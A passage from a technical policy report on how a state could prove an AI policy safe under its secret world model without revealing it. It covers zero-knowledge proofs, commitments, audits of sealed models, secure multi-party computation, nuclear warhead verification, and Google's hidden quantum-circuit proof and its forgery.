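In the grid example, suppose that the site's load can vary up to its maximum $L$, and that the owner certifies a policy that adds 3 MW. The rival can infer from the verdict alone that $L$ is at most 27 MW. But if the certificate includes a bound of 25 MW on the site's load, the rival learns that tighter bound too. The owner can avoid this by publishing the loosest certificate that works, which uses a bound of 27 MW. In a larger model this may not help, because the loosest certificate can depend on the secret rules.

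A better solution might be to hide the certificate too, as Luo and colleagues hide their chains of deductions. Zero-Knowledge Model Checking would need substantial changes to do this, because both sides use the ranking function to list the forbidden steps in the explicit scheme, and the checker has to confirm that the function's cases cover every state without overlapping in the symbolic one.

The size of a proof can also give the rival information. Shen and colleagues' method reveals roughly how many logic gates a secret circuit has. In the symbolic scheme, the rival can work out the number of secret rules from the number of claims. If that number rises between two versions of a world model, the rival can tell that the owner has added something. Adding dummy rules would hide this but make the proofs longer. The time it takes to produce a certificate may also depend on the system, so the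 owner should publish certificates on a fixed schedule.

### Proofs that a rival keeps for decades

A rival can store every commitment and proof it receives and attack them later with better computers. The location of a major substation may still be worth hiding in thirty years, so the owner needs to consider future quantum computers, since a large one could solve the discrete logarithm problem.

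For Pedersen's commitments, this would destroy the binding but not the hiding. An owner with such a computer could open an old commitment to any value and forge new proofs, but the rival still couldn't recover $L$, because the commitment fits every value equally well. This suits certification, because the owner's secrets may have to last for decades, while the rival mainly needs the proof to be sound when it receives it. If a policy is to run for many years, the owner should move the sealed values to a newer scheme and prove that they are unchanged before the old commitments stop binding it.

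A proof contains more than commitments, and each part must hide the secret equally well. The symbolic scheme's commitments are perfectly hiding, but Berrang and colleagues sketch a weaker guarantee for its range proofs, which show that numbers lie within a range. Under that guarantee, no computer with realistic resources can distinguish the range proofs from simulated ones that contain no secret. The original design of these range proofs supports a stronger claim, but an owner with long-lived secrets should want it proved for the complete scheme. The explicit scheme has the same strengths and weaknesses overall. A quantum computer could extract the secret number from its setup and forge proofs, but the random part of each commitment would still protect the owner.

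The earlier systems for logic and arithmetic use another kind of commitment. As Shen and colleagues describe it, the checker holds secret keys $v$ and $\Delta$, and the prover holds the secret $u$ together with

$$q = v + u\Delta.$$

To change $u$, the prover would have to guess $\Delta$. The checker's keys contain no information about $u$. If an honest dealer handed out these numbers, neither side could cheat even with unlimited computing power. In practice a cryptographic protocol replaces the dealer, and common versions begin with an exchange that relies on discrete logarithms. A rival that recorded the exchange might be able to use a quantum computer to recover the owner's secrets, which would be worse for the owner than a forged proof. A state using this method would therefore need a quantum-resistant exchange from the start.

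Proofs built from hash functions, like those of Ke and colleagues, don't use discrete logarithms, and cryptographers know of no quantum attack that would break them at suitable sizes. With these proofs, the rival's assurance is likely to last, but the owner's secrecy depends on the hash function remaining strong. Ke and colleagues' proof hides the input that triggers the fault in a faulty program. For a safe program, which is the case that matters for certification, they claim only that the checker doesn't have to receive the full chain of deductions.

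Quantum-resistant proofs can also be based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems on structured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack is far too slow to threaten current encryption standards, though the group expects it to improve. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that it doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. These assessments concern encryption and signatures, but a proof system that used structured lattices could have the same weakness.

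CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that the system stays secure if one scheme fails. For proofs about a hidden model, this advice helps only the rival. If the owner supplies two proofs and the rival requires both, a forger has to break both schemes. But both proofs are computed from the same hidden model, so the rival can learn the model by breaking the secrecy of either one.

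## Checking that a hidden model is true

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a policy is safe under the model the owner sealed, but not that the model is true. If the grid's owner seals $L = 5$ when the site really draws 25 MW, it can still give the rival a valid proof that adding 25 MW is safe, since $5 + 25 \le 30$. The actual load would reach $70 + 25 + 25 = 120$ MW and overload the grid.

*Ramifications of DARPA's Programming Computation on Encrypted Data Program* (2014), by Libicki, Tkacheva and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explains that cryptographic tools can check whether people follow a protocol, but not whether they enter true data. The parties can build a test for false data into the protocol if one exists, but cryptography can't create one. Without such a test, even a trusted person who saw all the data couldn't tell whether it was true. Arms inspectors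 face the same problem when they have to establish that a warhead used as a reference is real.

The owner may be mistaken, for instance because a faulty meter at the site reads 20 MW. It may have left the site out, in which case the model is wrong even if every number in it is correct. Or it may have sealed a number it knows is false. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) makes a similar distinction for declarations of nuclear warheads, which inspectors would have to check for both correctness and completeness.

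An error in the model endangers the rival only if it makes a policy look safer than it is. An owner that sealed $L = 28$ would lose 3 MW of useful capacity and harm nobody else. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to overstate the possible effects of an AI system where feasible.

An owner has little reason to lie about a policy that could hurt only its own people. It has more reason to lie if the harm would fall on the rival, or if it expects the rival to inspect parts of the model, because the owner may then falsify the entries it most wants to hide.

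### Opening entries at random

The owner can seal each entry of the model separately, so that it can open one without opening the others. Once it has sealed them all, it opens a random selection and the rival checks those entries against the world. If a fraction $f$ of the entries is false, $n$ openings include at least one false entry with a probability of about

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If 5 per cent of the entries are false, a rival that opens 60 entries has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. This is a good test for careless modelling or widespread fabrication. But if the model has 10,000 entries and only one is false, a rival that opens 60 will miss it more than 99 per cent of the time, and that entry could be $L$. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the rival would have to open 9,500 entries, because the chance of finding a single false entry equals the share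 of the model that the owner discloses.

The rival could sample only the entries that a particular proof depends on. If there are 100 of these, opening 60 gives a 60 per cent chance of finding a single false one, but it also reveals 60 per cent of the facts that matter most. Even in the broader audit, if 100 of the 10,000 entries are serious secrets, opening 60 at random has a 45 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

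Neither side should choose which entries to check, because the owner would pick true ones and the rival would pick the most secret. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a method that avoids this problem for a state that has promised to limit its silo-based missiles. The state seals a declaration about its silos, public random numbers determine which silos it must show to be empty, and satellites monitor them. The random numbers must be generated after the state seals the declaration. Otherwise, it could make the selected entries true and lie in the rest.

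Opening an entry shows only what the owner sealed, so the rival still needs a way to check that it is true. For a silo, a satellite image may be enough. For the thermal limit of a power line, the rival might have to send an engineer. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) combines sealed declarations with inspections. A state submits a sealed declaration of all its sensitive sites at the start, then reveals them in stages as inspections and diplomacy advance. The paper applies this idea to the possible denuclearisation of North Korea.

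Opening entries at random won't reveal omissions if the model only has entries for what the owner chose to include. The owner could instead seal one entry for every square on a map. To leave out a site, the owner would then have to seal a false entry describing its square as empty, and the rival could check that square from above if the entry were opened. Opening the entry for a square that really is empty reveals very little.

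RAND gives an example in which repeated inspections reveal almost nothing beyond the fact being checked. A country wants to prove that it has only ten missiles in a hundred silos. The other side inspects one silo at a time, and the country may move its missiles between inspections. After enough inspections, the other side can be confident of the number but still doesn't know where the missiles are. Most things described in a world model can't be moved like this. A river crossing or a substation stays where it is, so each inspection of part of the model reveals something that remains useful to the rival.

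A lie that escapes the first audit can still be caught later, because the owner can't change what it sealed. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a system in which treaty partners can challenge past commitments and verify selected parts of them. If a defector or a new satellite image later casts doubt on one entry, the rival could demand that the owner open it. How well this deters lying depends on the penalty. If the chance of detection were 0.6 per cent, the penalty would have to be more than 160 times the gain from lying.

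### Comparing the model with intelligence

A rival can compare the hidden model with reports from its own satellites and spies. Suppose the rival estimates the site's draw at 25 MW, plus or minus 15 per cent, which is the margin the CIA gave for the Soviet uranium plant. That puts the draw, in whole megawatts, between 22 and 28. The rival can then ask the owner to prove that the sealed $L$ is at least 22, using the same kind of range proof as for the policy itself, which an owner that had sealed 5 couldn't produce.

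An owner that sealed 22 does have one, and it could then certify an addition of 8 MW, which would bring the real load to 103 MW. The comparison therefore detects only lies larger than the rival's margin of error. It can also expose an omission if the rival has seen a substation in a square and the owner can't prove that the sealed entry for that square contains one.

The owner could also prove that the sealed loads of many sites add up to a total that the rival has measured, without revealing the load of any one site. Pedersen's commitments make this easy. An owner that understated one load would then have to overstate another to match the total. This audit relies on the same arithmetic as the CIA's subtraction method, so if only one site in the region is secret, the rival can find its load by subtracting the known loads from the total.

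In each comparison, the proof confirms the rival's estimate, and the request shows the owner how good the rival's intelligence is. A rival could also bluff by asking for a proof that $L$ is at least 27. If $L$ is lower, an honest owner would have to refuse, which would reveal that $L$ is below 27 and make the owner look like a cheat. A rival could use a few such requests to narrow down $L$ by binary search, so they should count towards any cap on questions.

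A deeper problem is that outsiders may be unable to measure what is hidden. Satellite operators, for example, want to avoid collisions without revealing their orbits, and RAND notes that a protocol for this could reject any orbit that disagrees with public observations. But *The Final Security Frontier* (Brandon, Stillman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a satellite's position hardly needs hiding, because ground stations can measure it precisely. The paper aims to protect the covariance matrices, which describe how uncertain the satellite's measurements are and can reveal the design of its sensors. Outsiders can't measure these matrices accurately, so they can't easily tell whether an operator has entered false ones.

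Most of the facts in a world model that a rival can check from outside are ones it could have learned anyway, and the secrets most worth hiding are often the hardest to check. Intelligence is most useful for the facts in between, which the rival knows roughly but the owner doesn't want it to know exactly.

### Sealing forecasts

The owner can also seal the model's forecasts and open them after the events. If the rival can estimate the region's total load from outside, for example from the heat of its power stations, it can compare the estimate with the forecast. A model with $L = 5$ forecasts 75 MW on an ordinary day, when the true load is 95 MW.

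To avoid being caught, the owner could add 20 MW of invented demand elsewhere in the region. Under the false model, a policy could then add only 5 MW, the same as under the true one. For this kind of quantity, an owner that gets its forecasts right gains nothing by lying. The check also works well for finding honest errors, because a faulty meter or a mistaken theory will produce bad forecasts even if no one suspects a problem.

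The owner must open every sealed forecast on a fixed timetable, or it could seal several and open only the one that came true. It must also prove, in zero knowledge, that each forecast came from the sealed model. Otherwise it could forecast with a true model and issue certificates from a false one.

Forecasts are much worse at testing how a system fails. In the example with two power lines, an owner that sealed a thermal limit of 100 MW instead of 60 MW would hide the risk of a blackout and still forecast every ordinary day correctly. If each line fails once in ten years on average, the rival would wait about five years for either line to fail.

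Small probabilities are just as difficult to check. Suppose a model puts the daily chance of a disaster at one in a million, while the true chance is one in a thousand. The rival would have to watch for more than eight years (about 3,000 days) to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one disaster. Certificates are mainly about events like these, so a long record of accurate forecasts would be weak evidence for the part of the model that matters most. The owner could test some of that part, for instance by switching off a line at night, but it is unlikely to cause a blackout just to test the model.

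Sealing a forecast keeps current information from the rival, as Philippe and colleagues' escrow does for military sites. Last month's fuel deliveries may be harmless to reveal even though next month's are not. But facts that don't change stay sensitive, and a rival that collects hundreds of opened forecasts may be able to work them out, much as an attacker reconstructs a database from its published totals.

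### Two private models

None of these checks reliably finds one well-chosen lie. The rival can protect itself more directly by keeping its own model and refusing to accept any policy that fails in it. With $m_O$ for the owner's model and $m_R$ for the rival's, a policy $\pi$ then gets the score

$$\min\{\psi(\pi, m_O),\ \psi(\pi, m_R)\}.$$

If the rival believes that $L$ may be as high as 28, only additions of up to 2 MW pass. The owner gains nothing by sealing 5 or 22, because larger additions would still fail under the rival's model. The owner's model can only lead to more refusals, which are useful when the owner knows of a danger that the rival has missed.

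The true limit is 5 MW, so this caution deprives the grid of 3 MW of harmless capacity. To get a larger addition approved, the owner would have to give the rival evidence that $L$ is lower than the rival fears. The owner can thus decide how much secrecy to give up in exchange for more capacity.

This arrangement resembles the Open Agency Architecture, which lets stakeholders hold different models. Kolly and Segerie describe the theory behind it, infra-Bayesianism, as a way to handle several world models at once and judge a policy by its worst expected result across them. Taking the lower of two scores is a simple case of this rule. But in their account people verify the models line by line, so keeping each side's model private would depart from the plan.

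One objection is that a failure shows the owner what the rival believes. Suppose a policy adding 3 MW fails. The owner knows that its own model passes the policy, so the rival's model must have caused the failure. If a policy adding 2 MW then passes, the owner knows that the rival's upper estimate is exactly 28. The rival learns nothing from either verdict, because its own model predicted the failure and it already believed that $L$ was no more than 28. In general, the stricter side reveals its beliefs to the more permissive one. An owner that learned how closely a rival had estimated its secret site could conceal the site better.

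Cryptography can't prevent this inference, but designers can make it less certain. *Privacy Technologies for Controlled Information Sharing in Coalition Operations* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype for disaster relief among nations with varying trust in each other. When two nations offer supplies, always choosing the cheaper offer would reveal which nation has lower costs, so the software chooses it only a set percentage of the time. The prototype can also combine the questions of whether a ship is close enough and whether it has enough room, so that a no doesn't reveal which condition failed.

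Certification could partly borrow both methods. A certifier could occasionally fail a safe policy at random, but must never pass a dangerous one at random. A single verdict on a policy that affects ten domains would also hide which of the rival's beliefs caused a failure, but then the policy's developers wouldn't know what to correct.

The rival can also misuse the arrangement by submitting a model that passes everything. Each joint verdict then depends on the owner's model alone, and the rival can search for $L$ as before. RAND describes the same trick in a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their wealth. A dishonest millionaire who knows the other has between 6 and 10 million dollars can enter 8 million and halve the range. The parties could discourage permissive models by requiring each side to seal its model for a year, because a rival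 with such a model would have no protection of its own during that time. A rival could also submit an absurdly pessimistic model just to block the owner's AI systems. The owner's main defence would be to do the same in return.

### Computing with both sides' secrets

If both sides know the policy, each can test it on its own model. The owner proves its result with a zero-knowledge proof, and the rival doesn't need to prove its own result to anyone. But some dangers can be found only by combining both sides' secrets. The owner's policy might move a convoy along a route where the rival plans a secret exercise, and neither side would find the clash by testing its own model. RAND suggests that allies could similarly look for conflicts between their war plans without exchanging them.

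Secure multi-party computation is meant for such cases. One common method splits each secret into random-looking pieces. Suppose the owner's $L = 25$, the rival's secret policy adds $x = 5$, and three computers keep only the last two digits of every sum. The owner sends the computers 61, 90 and 74, one number each, which add up to 225 and so leave 25. The rival sends them 38, 12 and 55, which add up to 105 and leave 5. Each computer adds its two numbers, giving 99, 2 and 29, and these add up to 130, which leaves 30. No computer has learned $L$ or $x$. A real protocol would also hide the sum and reveal only whether it was above 30, since the rival could subtract $x$ from the sum to find $L$.

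Addition is easy because each computer can do it alone. Varkel's *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (2026) explains that multiplying two secret numbers requires the computers to exchange messages, so the speed of a calculation often depends on the network between them.

Predicting satellite collisions is a realistic test of calculating with secret data. In 2009 an American and a Russian satellite collided and left more than 2,000 trackable fragments in orbit. Sharing precise trajectories would make such collisions easier to predict, but operators often keep their trajectories secret for commercial or military reasons. *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* (Kamm and Willemson, 2013) showed that computers can calculate the probability of a collision without revealing the orbits.

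Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, designed a method for two operators to calculate the probability of a collision without revealing their private data to each other or relying on a third party. The calculation requires a precise estimate of a double integral, but secure protocols typically work with whole numbers or logic gates. Hemenway and colleagues combined two older techniques. In one, called GMW after its inventors, the two sides exchange messages at many successive steps. In the other, one side prepares a scrambled version of the calculation, known as a garbled circuit, and the two evaluate it together with far fewer rounds of messages. Their security proof covers operators who follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should. They also show how to add authentication codes that force operators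 to follow the protocol.

The European Space Agency has since funded ShareSat, a system by the Estonian company Cybernetica. It builds on the company's earlier prototype (Valdma and Veskus, 2025, *Decade of Advancement*). ShareSat's three servers reveal only which objects may collide, how likely a collision is and when they will be closest. Varkel tested one component, which estimates a satellite's position between recorded points, on real trajectories from the agency. The simplest method was wrong by 15 km on average. A method using six points reduced the error to 3 cm but took about nine times as long.

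| Study | Calculation | Parties | Protects against | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemenway and colleagues | Collision probability | 2 operators | Curious parties, with an extension for cheats | A few minutes |
| Varkel, on ShareSat | Full analysis of one close approach | 3 servers | Curious parties | About 7 minutes |
| Brandon and colleagues | Steering to avoid a collision | 2 satellites | Curious parties | 7.38 seconds |
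| Brandon and colleagues | Joint inspection of an object | 3 satellites | Curious parties | 0.28 seconds |
| Brandon and colleagues | Joint inspection of an object | 3 satellites | Cheats | 2.7 seconds |

The times come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that secure computation is practical for a small, well-defined question. Brandon and colleagues ran their tests on hardware that can tolerate radiation in space. For organisations that don't trust each other, they recommend protocols that remain secure even if most participants cheat, and rival states would need at least that level of security. ShareSat's design assumes that its three servers follow the protocol and don't collude, so two rivals would have to agree on who runs the third server.

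None of these systems tests an AI policy against a world model, which would be a much larger calculation. Varkel estimates that finding positions between recorded points for a single close approach takes about 31,000 multiplications and 5,000 divisions of secret numbers. A zero-knowledge proof about a large world model could already involve millions of claims, and if each side had a secret, the two would have to work through those claims together.

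The satellite operators also have a reason to be honest that rival states may lack. An operator that enters a false orbit risks losing its own satellite, but an owner that enters a false world model may be putting only the rival at risk. RAND argues that secure computation suits parties with moderate trust in each other. If they trust each other fully, they can share their data openly, and if they trust each other too little, neither believes what the other enters.

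## Two trials of proof without disclosure

Nobody has yet certified an AI policy against a rival's hidden world model, but researchers have tried to verify claims about two other dangerous secrets without revealing them. Physicists have looked for ways to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning its design. In 2026, a team at Google proved that it had found a way for a quantum computer to break widely used cryptography with fewer resources, but did not reveal the method.

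### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Under past arms treaties, Washington and Moscow verified the destruction of missiles and bombers, but not of warheads. If a treaty covered warheads, inspectors would have to make sure that the host, the state that owns them, was not dismantling a mock-up and keeping the real weapon. They can't simply measure the object, because the measurements would reveal its design. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) notes a common view that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids this disclosure.

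In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed never collecting the sensitive data. They illustrate the principle with Alice, who wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the contents. If each bag holds 30 marbles and each bucket already held 5,412, he finds 5,442 in both, which tells him that the bags match but not how many marbles they hold.

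*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) applies this idea to neutrons. The host sends a beam of neutrons through the object onto a set of detectors. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with the negative of the picture.

Suppose the two sides agree that each detector should total 1,200 counts. The host preloads 800 counts on a detector where a genuine warhead would let 400 neutrons through, and 300 where it would let 900 through. If the object is genuine, every detector ends up near 1,200, which is also what a detector with no preload would show with nothing in the beam.

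The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything about the warhead either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. If the host uses neutrons for the preload too, each total has a mean of 1,200 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1200} \approx 35$, whatever the warhead's design. If the host could instead set a preload to exactly 800, the standard deviation would be only $\sqrt{400} = 20$, and an inspector who saw many such totals could work out that the warhead contributed 400 counts on average. With a Poisson preload, the inspector could have generated totals with the same distribution without any warhead, so the totals contain no information about it.

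A dishonest host could preload the negative of a fake. The inspector therefore decides at random, after the host has finished, which preloaded detectors to use on which object. If one object is a genuine reference and the other is a fake, the inspector has an even chance of pairing them wrongly and exposing the fraud. A cheat has only one chance in 32 of surviving five rounds. For $n$ objects including the reference, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, show that a cheating host escapes detection with a probability of at most

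$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that the test overlooks a mismatch. With ten objects and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 19 per cent for one round.

### From metal cubes to uranium

Philippe and colleagues built a small version at Princeton. Their detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, so the tube stores its count without electronics that either side could tamper with. They used patterns of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads, and tested them from one direction with seven detectors and an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles.

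They then calculated how often an honest match would deviate from that total by at least as much as the object they had tested. For a matching object, this was 47 per cent of the time. For three of the fakes, made by mirroring the pattern, adding a steel cube or removing one, it was less than once in a trillion. But when they replaced one steel cube with aluminium, it was 1.3 per cent. An inspector who rejected everything below 5 per cent would catch this fake, but would also reject one honest object in twenty. More neutrons or repeated tests would better separate this fake from an honest object.

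Fast neutrons also distinguish isotopes poorly, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with a cheaper grade. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. The host keeps the same filter, whose composition is secret, in the beam for both the reference and the object under test. Inspectors can compare the two results but can't tell how much of the absorption comes from the filter. Five minutes of measurement per object was enough to expose the wrong mixture in a test that used molybdenum and tungsten in place of plutonium isotopes. A box that imitated a genuine cylinder passed when the beam hit it end-on, but failed when it was turned by 45 or 90 degrees.

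The host has to supply a new filter for each angle, because inspectors could otherwise combine the measurements to work out the design. Fichtlscherer and colleagues simulated part of a related scheme in which each measurement gives a single number, and reconstructed simple layered spheres from 1,030 of these numbers. Their simulation left out the secret filter and assumed perfectly symmetrical objects, so it doesn't defeat the full scheme. But it gives the host a reason to limit measurements, because many of them together could reveal the design. The owner of a world model has the same reason to limit pass-or-fail answers.

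The most recent test used real uranium. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, wanted equipment that both sides could inspect completely. Modern chips contain millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to check, so the team built a counter from about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to examine individually. It counts neutrons at only two energies, one at which uranium-235 absorbs them strongly and one at which uranium hardly absorbs them. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors. This result comes from two days when the neutron source was stable; on another day, the source's output varied by more than 15 per cent. The team has not yet tested the counter on objects with the wrong shape.

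### The need for a genuine warhead

These methods can show that two objects match, but not that either is a warhead. A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, examined the 2014 proposal and saw no way to avoid using a reference warhead that inspectors already trusted for other reasons (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). Without one, a set of empty containers could pass the test because they all matched. Engel and Danagoulian describe how inspectors might get a reference by visiting a missile base unannounced, choosing a deployed weapon at random, and guarding it jointly with the host until the test.

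The panel also found that the method protects the design only when the test runs without errors. If a genuine warhead is slightly out of position, its edges appear in the counts. If the beam is too weak, part of the preload remains visible, and if the beam never comes on, inspectors see the entire negative. Small errors could also add up over many tests. The panel suggested mixing up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that an unusual count can't be traced to a position.

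To check that the equipment works, inspectors would also want to see it reject a fake, but a rejection can expose the preload. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) describes a later demonstration of an imaging system on both matching and non-matching objects.

No treaty has used any of these methods. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

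A proof about a hidden world model would fail more safely than a neutron measurement. If a policy overloads the grid, the owner has no valid proof to send, and the rival learns only that the policy failed. But a trusted reference would be harder to find, because a country has only one power grid and inspectors couldn't pick one from many of the same design, as they can with warheads. Preloaded electricity meters might show that two sites draw the same power, but the rival would still need to know how much one of them draws.

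### Google's proof of a quantum attack

Bitcoin and many other systems use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break because it relies on a version of the discrete logarithm problem. In March 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google Quantum AI, announced two circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, that would greatly reduce the computing resources needed for the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time. The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

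They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate, could run either circuit in minutes. No machine of this size exists yet.

Security teams needed to know what resources a quantum attack would require to decide how quickly to replace the vulnerable cryptography, but publishing the attack circuits would help attackers. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) says that Google consulted the US government and published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits.

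The proof covers point addition, the step that accounts for most of the cost. For the version with fewer qubits, it shows that the team has a circuit of at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates that gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. The version with fewer gates has limits of 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Anyone can then estimate the cost of the whole attack from a public formula. For a 256-bit key processed 16 bits at a time, the version with fewer qubits needs

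$$\left(2.7\text{ million} + 3 \times 2^{16}\right)\left(\frac{2 \times 256}{16} - 4\right) \approx 81 \text{ million gates},$$

which is within the announced 90 million.

A hash function generated the test inputs from the secret circuit itself, so the team couldn't choose inputs that happened to suit a faulty circuit. If a circuit were wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

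$$0.99^{9024} \approx 2^{-130}.$$

The attack can tolerate errors on up to 1 per cent of inputs, so the circuit doesn't have to be perfect.

To produce the proof, the team wrote an ordinary program that reads the secret circuit, counts its qubits and gates, and runs the tests. They ran it inside SP1, software that proves a program ran correctly. SP1's own proofs don't fully hide the input, so the team wrapped them in a proof from a system called Groth16, which does hide it. In principle, an owner could use the same tools for certification, with a verifier as the program and the world model as the secret input.

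*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, an assessment by the cryptography company Symbolic Software, points out that the proof covers neither the rest of the attack nor the estimate of physical qubits. It also objects that outsiders can only confirm a claim that Google chose. If the circuit had been published, they could have looked for mistakes and improvements. A rival that receives a certificate for a hidden model would likewise be able to confirm only the claim its owner chose, and could not examine the model itself.

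### The forged proof

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes a proof that the security company Trail of Bits published in April for a circuit it did not have. The circuit supposedly used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which would have beaten both of Google's circuits. Google's verification software accepted the proof because the company had exploited errors in the program that tested circuits and counted their qubits and gates.

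The cryptography had correctly proved that the program ran, but the program was faulty. Google fixed it, and the company's own claims stood.

Trail of Bits could have forged any gate count, not only the suspicious count of zero. If it had claimed a modest improvement, nobody could have distinguished the forgery from a real discovery by looking at the proof. The same weakness in a certification scheme would let an owner obtain valid-looking certificates for dangerous policies. Both sides therefore need to examine the verifier's code before they rely on it, and ideally prove that it is correct. They also need to keep the code short. A program that only checks a finished mathematical proof can be much shorter than Google's, which had to simulate whole circuits.

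Trail of Bits says it could find the flaws only because Google had published the program and detailed instructions for using it. The owner of a world model can likewise publish its verifier while keeping the model secret.

Warhead inspectors face the same problem with hardware. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply several copies of the instrument and that the host take apart all but two randomly chosen copies. If two of ten copies contained hidden changes, the chance that both would be left intact would be 1 in 45. Software is easier in this respect, because both sides can check that they have identical copies.

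### How the secret got out

The circuits stayed secret for about two months. At the start of June, André Schrottenloher of Inria, a French research institute, published his own circuits for point addition. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, compares them with Google's:

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
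| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits need slightly more qubits than Google's but about a tenth fewer gates, and they gave public evidence that Google's figures were achievable. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvements, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team never expected the secret to last the year. The most demanding step in point addition is a multiplication, and a few months earlier the team had published a more compact way to multiply in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read the earlier papers and realized that the method could be used for point addition.

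Gidney thinks such secrets would be hard to keep even without this clue. Announcing a hidden solution attracts more people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals or hostile states can also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. He concludes that "we should just publish openly."

Certificates could help a rival in similar ways. Suppose an owner proves that its secret AI policy can keep a power grid stable with half the usual reserve capacity. The proof may reveal nothing about how the policy works, but it tells the rival's engineers that the goal is achievable. Sealing only a few entries in the world model also shows the rival's spies where to look, so the owner would do better to seal ordinary entries too. Anyone who holds the random numbers that open the commitments also becomes a target.

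However, a rival can rediscover only some kinds of secret this way. Schrottenloher could find an efficient circuit without seeing Google's because both follow from the same mathematics. A rival could likewise rediscover a method for simulating blackouts or the design of an AI policy. But mathematics can't show that a site in a particular valley draws 25 MW. To learn that, the rival needs observations, or traces like the photograph and journal articles that the CIA used to reconstruct the Urals grid. If an owner can keep its locations and quantities hidden, it should therefore expect its methods to become known sooner.

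## Neutral institutions as intermediaries

Zero-knowledge proofs can't yet cover a model of a whole country. Neither side can produce a proof alone when the rival's policy and the owner's model are both secret. An older solution is a trusted intermediary, which receives each side's secrets, runs the check and shares only the result both sides agreed to release. A machine might do this job, but most experience so far is with institutions.

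In the power-grid example, the owner tells a neutral institution how much power the secret site draws, the rival tells it how much load the policy adds, and the institution reports only a pass or a fail. The institution can run an ordinary verifier at full speed. If the owner agrees, it can also send an engineer to read the site's meter, which no cryptographic protocol can do. The verdicts still leak information about the site, so the parties would have to limit the number of questions as before.

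### What both sides must trust

Both sides must believe that the institution is competent, reports truthfully, keeps secrets and can keep out spies. An incompetent institution might miss errors in its verifier like the ones Trail of Bits used to forge a proof. A dishonest one could harm the rival by passing a dangerous policy, or deprive the owner of useful capacity by failing a safe one. Secrecy matters most to the owner, though a rival that submits a secret policy needs it too. Even if the institution's leaders do nothing wrong, a spy on the staff or at the company that supplies the computers could copy a model or change a verdict without their knowledge.

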